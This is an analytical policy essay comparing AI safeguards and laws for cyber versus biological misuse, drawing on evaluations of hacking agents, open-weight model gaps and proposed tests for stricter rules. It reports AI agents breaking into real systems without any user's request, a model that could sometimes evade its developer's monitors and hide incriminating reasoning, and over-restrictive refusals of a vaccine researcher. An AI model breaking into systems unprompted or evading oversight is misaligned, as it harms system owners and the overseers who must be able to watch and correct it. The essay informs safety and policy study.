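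Institutional standing has a similar role in biology. OpenAI reviews an institution's "biosafety controls", a term from laboratory oversight, but the preference for institutions may have another origin. Institutions are easier to bill, sue and inspect than individuals, so a cautious company might have started with them even if biosafety committees had never existed. Anthropic could also have drawn on official ideas about vetting laboratories for its programme through its work with the US government.

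The contrast between the two fields has also become less sharp. Authorisation is enough under hacking law, but Anthropic no longer treats it as enough, so an independent hacker with a client's written permission can't join its tier for simulated attacks.

Some of Anthropic's criteria look more like export licensing. The company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities to another use, and whether an organisation's legal environment could let someone compel access. Export officials routinely ask similar questions about the buyers of sensitive goods. The resemblance is strong, but the criteria could equally come from the need to stop approved customers from passing on a dangerous tool.

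### What the AI laws count

Legislators have since included both fields in laws about AI itself. The difference between them is clear in California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), which requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

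The harm must also happen in one of three ways. For biology, the model only has to give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model itself carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The third way is for the model to evade its developer's or user's control.

Suppose a criminal asks a model for an exploit, uses it to shut down a payment network and causes $5 billion in damage. The model gave expert help, but a human ran the attack, so the cyber clause probably doesn't apply. If a terrorist used equally expert advice from a model to release a virus that killed 51 people, the biological clause would apply.

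The gap matters because human hackers directed the most serious known attacks that used AI. The attackers behind GTG-1002 automated most of their work but still chose the targets and approved important steps. A court might well call that meaningful oversight, so the campaign might have fallen outside the definition even if it had caused a billion-dollar loss. Yet the findings at the start of SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking among the legislature's concerns.

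California's legislature had earlier considered less narrow wording. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered a model that carried out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or provided "precise instructions" for one, if the attack caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. When the legislature tried again, a California State Assembly committee's analysis gave the new definition in the same terms as the final law, so members could see that it treated the fields differently.

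The findings in SB 53 don't explain the change. One possible reason is the old assumption that the person who breaks into a computer is responsible for the break-in, whoever made the tools. But SB 1047 included instructions even though that assumption already existed, so this is a guess.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model behind chatbots. The exclusion can apply if the information is in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with rival models in June 2026 would therefore not have helped the company under this exclusion.

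New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copied California's definition, including its clauses on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The law firm Morrison Foerster also concludes that the two definitions match. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will generally give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

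Neither state requires a developer to block any particular request. The definition affects what large developers must assess, publish and report, and they can treat human-run cyberattacks as catastrophic in their own policies.

### Europe and the White House

The European Union treats cyber and biological misuse almost equally. Its code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models lists both among four systemic risks, alongside loss of control and harmful manipulation. In the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the test for each field includes whether a model significantly lowers barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases their potential impact, so it covers human hackers who use a model as a tool.

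The two entries still differ slightly. The biological entry includes accidents as well as attacks, and covers weapons and materials, as biological law does. The cyber entry is limited to large-scale, sophisticated attacks and lists automated vulnerability discovery as one way a model could contribute. Anthropic lets the public use Fable 5.2 to find vulnerabilities in source code. This doesn't necessarily breach the code that developers sign, because each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can take defensive benefits and existing safeguards into account.

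Signing the code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that developers that follow it comply with the AI Act.

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes the opposite approach to California and puts cyber first. Officials must design a secret test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention biology, so a model that excelled at virology but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

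The order also relies on the older law. It tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access or damage computers without authorisation, under statutes including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. At the same time, it promotes access for defenders, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It does not require a licence for new models, although ten days later the government used export controls to halt two of them.

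| Rule | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Creation or use of a weapon that causes mass casualties | Attacks on critical infrastructure that the model conducts or gives precise instructions for |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Expert-level assistance | Attacks by the model without meaningful human oversight |
| EU code of practice | Lower barriers or greater impact | Lower barriers or greater impact, for large-scale sophisticated attacks |
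| US order of June 2026 | Not mentioned | Decides which models the voluntary framework covers |

Recent events probably explain the order's focus better than a long legal tradition does. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to cyber defenders in April, and the company says it worked closely with the government on the order's approach in the ten weeks before the end of June. Officials were responding to a model that was unusually good at hacking. Chan and colleagues complain that developers and policymakers have no clear, consistently applied boundaries for the riskiest biological capabilities. The order leaves biology out, so it doesn't set those boundaries.

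### Real differences and accidents of history

The best reason for treating authorisation differently in the two fields is that a computer's owner can consent to an attack on it. If a bank hires someone to break into its own network, the bank accepts most of the risk. Nobody can consent on behalf of everyone who might catch a new virus, so biologists need a public body or institution to decide whether an experiment is worth the danger. This difference does not depend on how long either field has had rules.

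In cybersecurity, a system owner's permission to test has limits. A bank can't consent for its customers, whose data a careless tester might expose, or for other companies that run the same software. An exploit written for a widely used program works against those companies too. The owner's permission is therefore a good reason to help someone test one company's settings, but a weaker reason to give them a new exploit for software that millions of people use.

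Physical materials are easier to control than code. A laboratory can lock up a vial and count it, but anyone who receives an exploit can copy it in a second. This is partly why governments regulate dangerous pathogens more closely than code, and why the Wassenaar export controls caused so much trouble when they applied to ordinary conversations between engineers.

Other practices inherited from biology fit AI misuse less well. Much of biology's institutional review is about biosafety, which Chan and colleagues define as preventing harm from accidents in legitimate research, whereas biosecurity is mainly about deliberate harm. A biosafety committee can tell an AI company that a laboratory has suitable equipment and trained staff, but it is much less able to tell whether one of those staff wants to hurt people. For example, Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, had the institutional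 credentials a developer would ask for.

Institutional affiliation still has some value, because an employer can notice strange behaviour and the police know where to start investigating after an incident. But a developer that turns away every biologist without an institution also excludes computational researchers who never handle pathogens and so would have little for a biosafety committee to review.

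Chance events shaped the law too. When Congress wrote its first computer crime law in 1984, a House committee report cited *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer. One man's mail order of plague bacteria in 1995 and the anthrax letters of 2001 strongly influenced the rules on owning pathogens. If legislators had first faced a worm that caused a billion dollars in damage and a clumsy salad-bar poisoning, they might have written stricter rules for malware than for bacteria.

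Security law also developed when hacking had no scarce ingredient that a government could control. The strongest AI models are now such an ingredient, at least while a few companies run them on their own servers and decide who uses them. Checking users and keeping records is practical for those models, whereas controlling exploits never was, so the absence of licences in older hacking law is weak evidence about whether access to a model should need one. If someone publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download, governments will again be trying to control something that people can copy.

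## Whether cyber safeguards should become as strict as biological ones

AI developers chose their more lenient cyber rules when models could help a hacker with only parts of an attack. Since April 2026, government testers have watched AI agents (models that use software tools and choose their own next steps) carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks with nobody directing them.

Developers already restrict some cyber requests strictly. Anthropic's public models route requests to write exploits to a weaker model, and the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. The open question is whether developers should restrict other security work, especially the search for vulnerabilities, as tightly as they restrict virology.

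### What hacking agents can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are networks built for practice attacks. One, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network with about 20 machines and weak defences. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In May, a newer version of the model finished it in six of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six could be luck, so completing the second range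 is better evidence of progress.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In its test setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which implies nearly threefold growth in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth.

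Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI couldn't say by how much, because the two models solved almost all of its longest tasks, and only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When the researchers let one OpenAI model process five times as much text, the length of tasks it could manage rose from three hours to about ten and a half. An attacker with a larger budget can therefore get much more out of the same model, and tests with small budgets understate the risk.

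The newest result, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), comes from a much harder range called Zero Energy. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, with strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

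AISI told the models to gain control of the research department's Windows machines but gave them no hints about how to do it. The models ran their own experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons to interpret this result cautiously. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they never had to break in from outside.

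The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Many real networks are less well protected than the simulated one.

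OpenAI had other evidence when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

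OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and one browser and one operating system are a small sample. A model can also reach it by carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish. Results from outside testing are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on tasks involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

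### Break-ins that no user asked for

AI agents also broke into real systems in 2026. The ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that a combination of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that four versions of Claude breached other organisations' systems.

These incidents were not misuse, because no user had set out to attack those systems. OpenAI uses refusals, classifiers and account monitoring to guard against malicious users. It plans separately for a model that exceeds its instructions, by training the model to respect limits, isolating it during tests and stopping suspicious actions.

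The incidents therefore shouldn't raise estimates of how many users are malicious. They are still evidence of what agents could do if misused, because the agents got into real systems, not only cyber ranges.

### What better agents change

AISI measured what the Astra models could do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker (their "uplift"). For a beginner, the two measures are nearly the same, because a beginner has almost no chance of taking over a hardened network without help. A skilled group might have got in anyway, so the models would mainly save it time.

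Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in April that the new models were "not finding new attacks", according to Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*. Later in the year he repeated the point, but said that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws at a scale and pace "once unimaginable", according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. Old methods can do a lot of extra damage if many more people can use them.

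Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported in April on an open letter from the UK's business secretary, Liz Kendall. She wrote that the most serious attacks had long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was changing. Skill still helps, though, and AISI expects that a human steering the AI agent could improve its results.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try 1,000 similar networks for $168,000 without hiring anyone. One person could send as many malicious requests as a large gang once did, which would raise the share of requests that are malicious even if the number of criminals stayed the same.

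According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. Astra came out in September, so these figures can't show its effect.

An AI developer that reviews conversations the next morning could easily find that an attack had already finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took just over five. The cyber security agencies of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand say AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, according to Professional Security's *Five Eyes on AI*. Haigh now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, not days.

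Better agents can help the developer detect misuse, because a long run gives monitors more to examine. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If a criminal had run that attack on OpenAI's servers, monitors would have had hours of activity to examine, whereas an exploit produced in a single answer might have left them only one exchange.

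Trained refusals have also improved. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts can still succeed, however. If each attempt were independent and no classifier or monitor intervened, someone who tried ten times against Astra would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

Some of that monitoring involves reading the model's written reasoning, which has become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. A criminal who got past the refusals might give the same instruction. None of these methods works on an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer.

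The same agents also help defenders find and repair flaws. ITPro reports that two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. System owners who can't install fixes quickly benefit much less.

| Factor | What better agents change | Case for stricter cyber rules |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Rises, most of all for people who couldn't run an attack themselves | Stronger |
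| Skill needed | Falls, though experts still get more from the same model | Stronger |
| Scale | Rises, because one person can run many attacks cheaply | Stronger |
| Speed | Rises, with some whole attacks finished within a day | Stronger, especially for blocking in real time |
| Detection | Easier on the developer's servers, impossible on the attacker's own | Mixed |
| Defenders' gain | Rises where owners can repair what the agent finds | Weaker |

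### Raising cyber to the biological standard

British officials have come closest to asking for cyber safeguards as strict as biological ones. After the agents' break-ins, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. He said that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough". The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Both men were talking about AI in general or about agents acting on their own, and Whitehouse did not mention biology in his statement.

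Their reasoning is strong when applied to misuse. Developers blocked biological requests in real time because banning a user after the first success would be too late. When an agent can take over a network overnight, a ban also comes too late for that victim, and possibly for hundreds of others if the attacker ran many copies of the agent. Developers also restricted biological requests before anyone had proved that models gave dangerous uplift. It would be odd to demand more proof in cyber, where criminals and spies already use AI in attacks.

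But besides blocking in real time, Anthropic's biological safeguards cover whole subjects, including a great deal of harmless work. An equivalent rule in cyber would take the best scanning tools away from programmers and administrators just when Haigh is telling them to fix flaws within hours. Anyone willing to break the law could switch to an open-weight model, while many companies would hesitate to send their code through one their lawyers hadn't approved. A developer can meet Whitehouse's demand for real-time oversight without blocking the whole subject.

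### Keeping cyber looser

Two claims support looser cyber rules. The first is that defenders need help from AI models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. The second is that strict rules on closed models achieve little because open-weight models soon catch up.

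Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks are fairly close to one another. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Lyptus estimates the delay at 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

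Open-weight models are often cheaper too. AISI put the cost of a long cyber-range attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Open-weight models also have safeguards that are weak or easy to remove. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it still performed significantly below the newest closed models.

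Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, has made the best-known defence of open models on this point. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become freely downloadable in April. He thought GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of disaster. A wave of serious flaws and break-ins that people called Black October followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous. He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works, which he distinguishes from public infrastructure going down.

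Barry's estimate casts some doubt on the comparison with Mythos. Lambert's dates put GLM-5.3's release no later than about mid-September. A model six or seven months behind then would match the closed models of February or March, which came before Mythos Preview.

Open models are nevertheless getting better at generating exploits, the skill that made Mythos worrying. In July an executive at the security company Semgrep said that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at this, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. By November the research institute Epoch AI had used the open model GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the model used published fixes that hadn't yet reached users to work out how to exploit the flaws they repaired, but it failed against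 Chrome. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the malicious web page.

The strongest reply to the argument from open models is that a delay of half a year still helps defenders. AISI describes the delay as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar. In Verizon's figures, organisations took 55 days to fix half of their exploited flaws. If they kept fixing half of the remainder every 55 days, 22% would still be open after four months and 7% after seven. The last few flaws usually take longer than that, and many are in equipment that nobody patches, but the extra three months could still matter to a lot of organisations.

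This reply supports blocking exploit writing on closed models, which slows attackers more than defenders. It is a much weaker reason to block finding flaws, because defenders need help finding them to use the preparation time. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, so the preparation time for Astra is already running out.

### Loosening biology

Some researchers think biological safeguards should instead be loosened to be more like cyber ones. One scientist working on a vaccine for Lassa fever, a disease that has recently resurged in Nigeria, asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek for help with choosing viral sequences. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their answers, while DeepSeek helped the scientist design parts of the vaccine. This is one person's account, but it shows how restrictions can burden some researchers more than others. A researcher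 in a rich country may have a large institution to vouch for them and colleagues to ask instead.

Anthropic has accepted part of the complaint and reduced its biology blocks in August, as The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* describes. But the change mainly helped people with everyday questions, and a vaccine designer still needs Anthropic's approval to get help from the strongest model.

Vaccine and drug researchers can also argue that if the availability of open models such as DeepSeek and GLM is a reason to let hackers' questions through, virologists' questions should be let through too. And as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, weapons programmes have failed more often for lack of practical skill than for lack of information.

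The argument from open models is weaker in biology for two reasons. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber skills, and AISI warns against applying it to anything else. Defenders also can't make everyone immune to a new virus in half a year.

There is evidence that models also help with some of the dangerous work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to be able to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus with models as with the internet alone. Writing a plan is not the same as carrying it out, and the larger Active Site trial found no clear effect on whether novices completed the work. But the planning result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models add nothing.

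There is a good case for loosening biological safeguards for particular tasks, but not for the field as a whole. For example, choosing which parts of a known virus a vaccine should target is very different from making a virus spread more easily, so a classifier that blocks both as virology blocks too much.

### One method with different lines

OpenAI says it already applies "the same principle" to cyber as to biology. In June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, it described how it would strengthen safeguards and bring in outside experts. It did much the same for cyber in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Anthropic also uses classifiers, weaker fallback models and vetted access in both fields, though its formal thresholds differ.

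This position fits the weighing formula best, and it lets a developer change the rules for one kind of cyber request without changing the others. If agents make one kind much more dangerous, the developer can restrict it without restricting code review.

However, "the same principle" could justify almost any result. Because nobody knows the numbers, a company under pressure from many frustrated programmers could choose low estimates of cyber harm and present its lenient restrictions as the result of a neutral method. A biologist without a large group applying similar pressure would struggle to prove that the company had applied the method more strictly to biology. Outsiders can check whether a developer is consistent only if the developer says in advance what evidence would make it change its restrictions.

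### Conditions for equal treatment

Four tests would provide such evidence. They start from the invented cyber example used earlier, in which one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, the model raises that attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack causes $1 million of damage. The expected harm is therefore $10 a request, and the benefit is about $50.

An attack that spreads by itself faster than operators can patch would increase the harm. Testers could release an agent's code on an isolated copy of the systems that hospitals or power companies use, then compare how long it takes to reach half of the vulnerable machines with how long operators need to patch or disconnect half of them. If the code usually spread faster than operators could respond, the developer would have to take the worst case seriously. Lloyd's estimated that a global ransomware worm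 could cost almost $200 billion. If more than one in 50,000 successful attacks caused a loss of that size, the average harm per successful attack would pass $5 million, the expected harm would pass $50 a request, and the developer should block such requests.

A second test measures uplift, which is how much the model adds to an attacker's chance of success. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and the models started further inside the network than AISI intended. Mathur reports that the next version will test agents from both outside and inside the network. Testers should also add a security team that can respond, then compare attackers who have the model with attackers who have only free tools. With the invented figures, the developer should block once uplift exceeds five percentage points.

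The developer also needs to know whether blocking still denies attackers anything. Testers can find out by giving the best open-weight model the same task as the closed model. If the open-weight model succeeds as often, the closed model gives attackers close to zero uplift, and blocking mostly hurts honest users. Unless this test favours blocking, neither of the others can justify a stricter rule.

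Finally, wider vetted access could reduce the losses a strict rule imposes on honest users. Most security workers might get approval within days, and the weaker fallback model might meet most of the remaining need. If the average loss to honest users then fell below $10 a request, the developer should block even with the original estimates of harm.

| Condition | Result that would favour blocking | Position in December 2026 |
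|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading attacks outrun patching on critical systems | More than 1 success in 50,000 leads to a $200 billion loss | AISI's published ranges test one network at a time |
| Agents beat active defenders | Uplift above five percentage points | Astra beat a hardened network with no security team |
| Open-weight models can't do the same | A clear gap in success on the same task | Probably met for Astra until some time in 2027 |
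| Honest users lose little from a block | Average loss below $10 a request | Partly met, but higher access tiers exclude individuals |

Lambert's distinction provides a rougher check on the first condition. The case for equal treatment remains weak if AI-assisted attacks only keep technology companies busy with repairs, but becomes much stronger if they repeatedly shut down hospitals, water or electricity faster than engineers can restore them. Tests on isolated systems are better than waiting for this evidence, because waiting means people have to suffer the attacks first.

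Even if a test favoured blocking, the developer should block only the requests that contribute to the attack in question. Anthropic already prohibits help with making malware, so the main change would be to its rules on searching for vulnerabilities. It might have to limit searches of software that runs critical systems to vetted users. Help with writing patches and reading logs would stay open, because it adds little to any attack.

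### How the developers' thresholds compare

OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber measures what a model can do without human help against hardened targets. It doesn't account for how far an attack would spread, whether defenders could patch in time, or whether open models can do the same. Astra could therefore reach the threshold even though nobody had shown that an attack would spread widely or that defenders couldn't patch in time. Leaving out these factors makes sense for a threshold meant to trigger precautions early, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to whether the public should be able to use such models to scan code.

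The threshold could also miss a dangerous model. WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and it infected machines whose owners had not installed the fix. A model that was good at writing such worms but couldn't break into a hardened browser might stay below Critical because its targets would not be hardened, even though it would easily meet the self-spreading condition.

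Google DeepMind's thresholds are closer to these conditions because they refer to expected harm in both fields. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI's framework comes nearest to the open-model condition because it has a clause on rivals that release similarly capable models without safeguards.

OpenAI's High thresholds for biology and cyber are hard to compare because the biology threshold concerns help to novices, while the cyber threshold concerns automation and scale. A trial could make the comparison easier by measuring how much AI helps novices hack. Researchers would give one group of beginners an AI agent with its safeguards off and another group only free hacking tools, then count how many in each group broke into a defended practice network. Active Site has already run a trial of this design in a biology laboratory.
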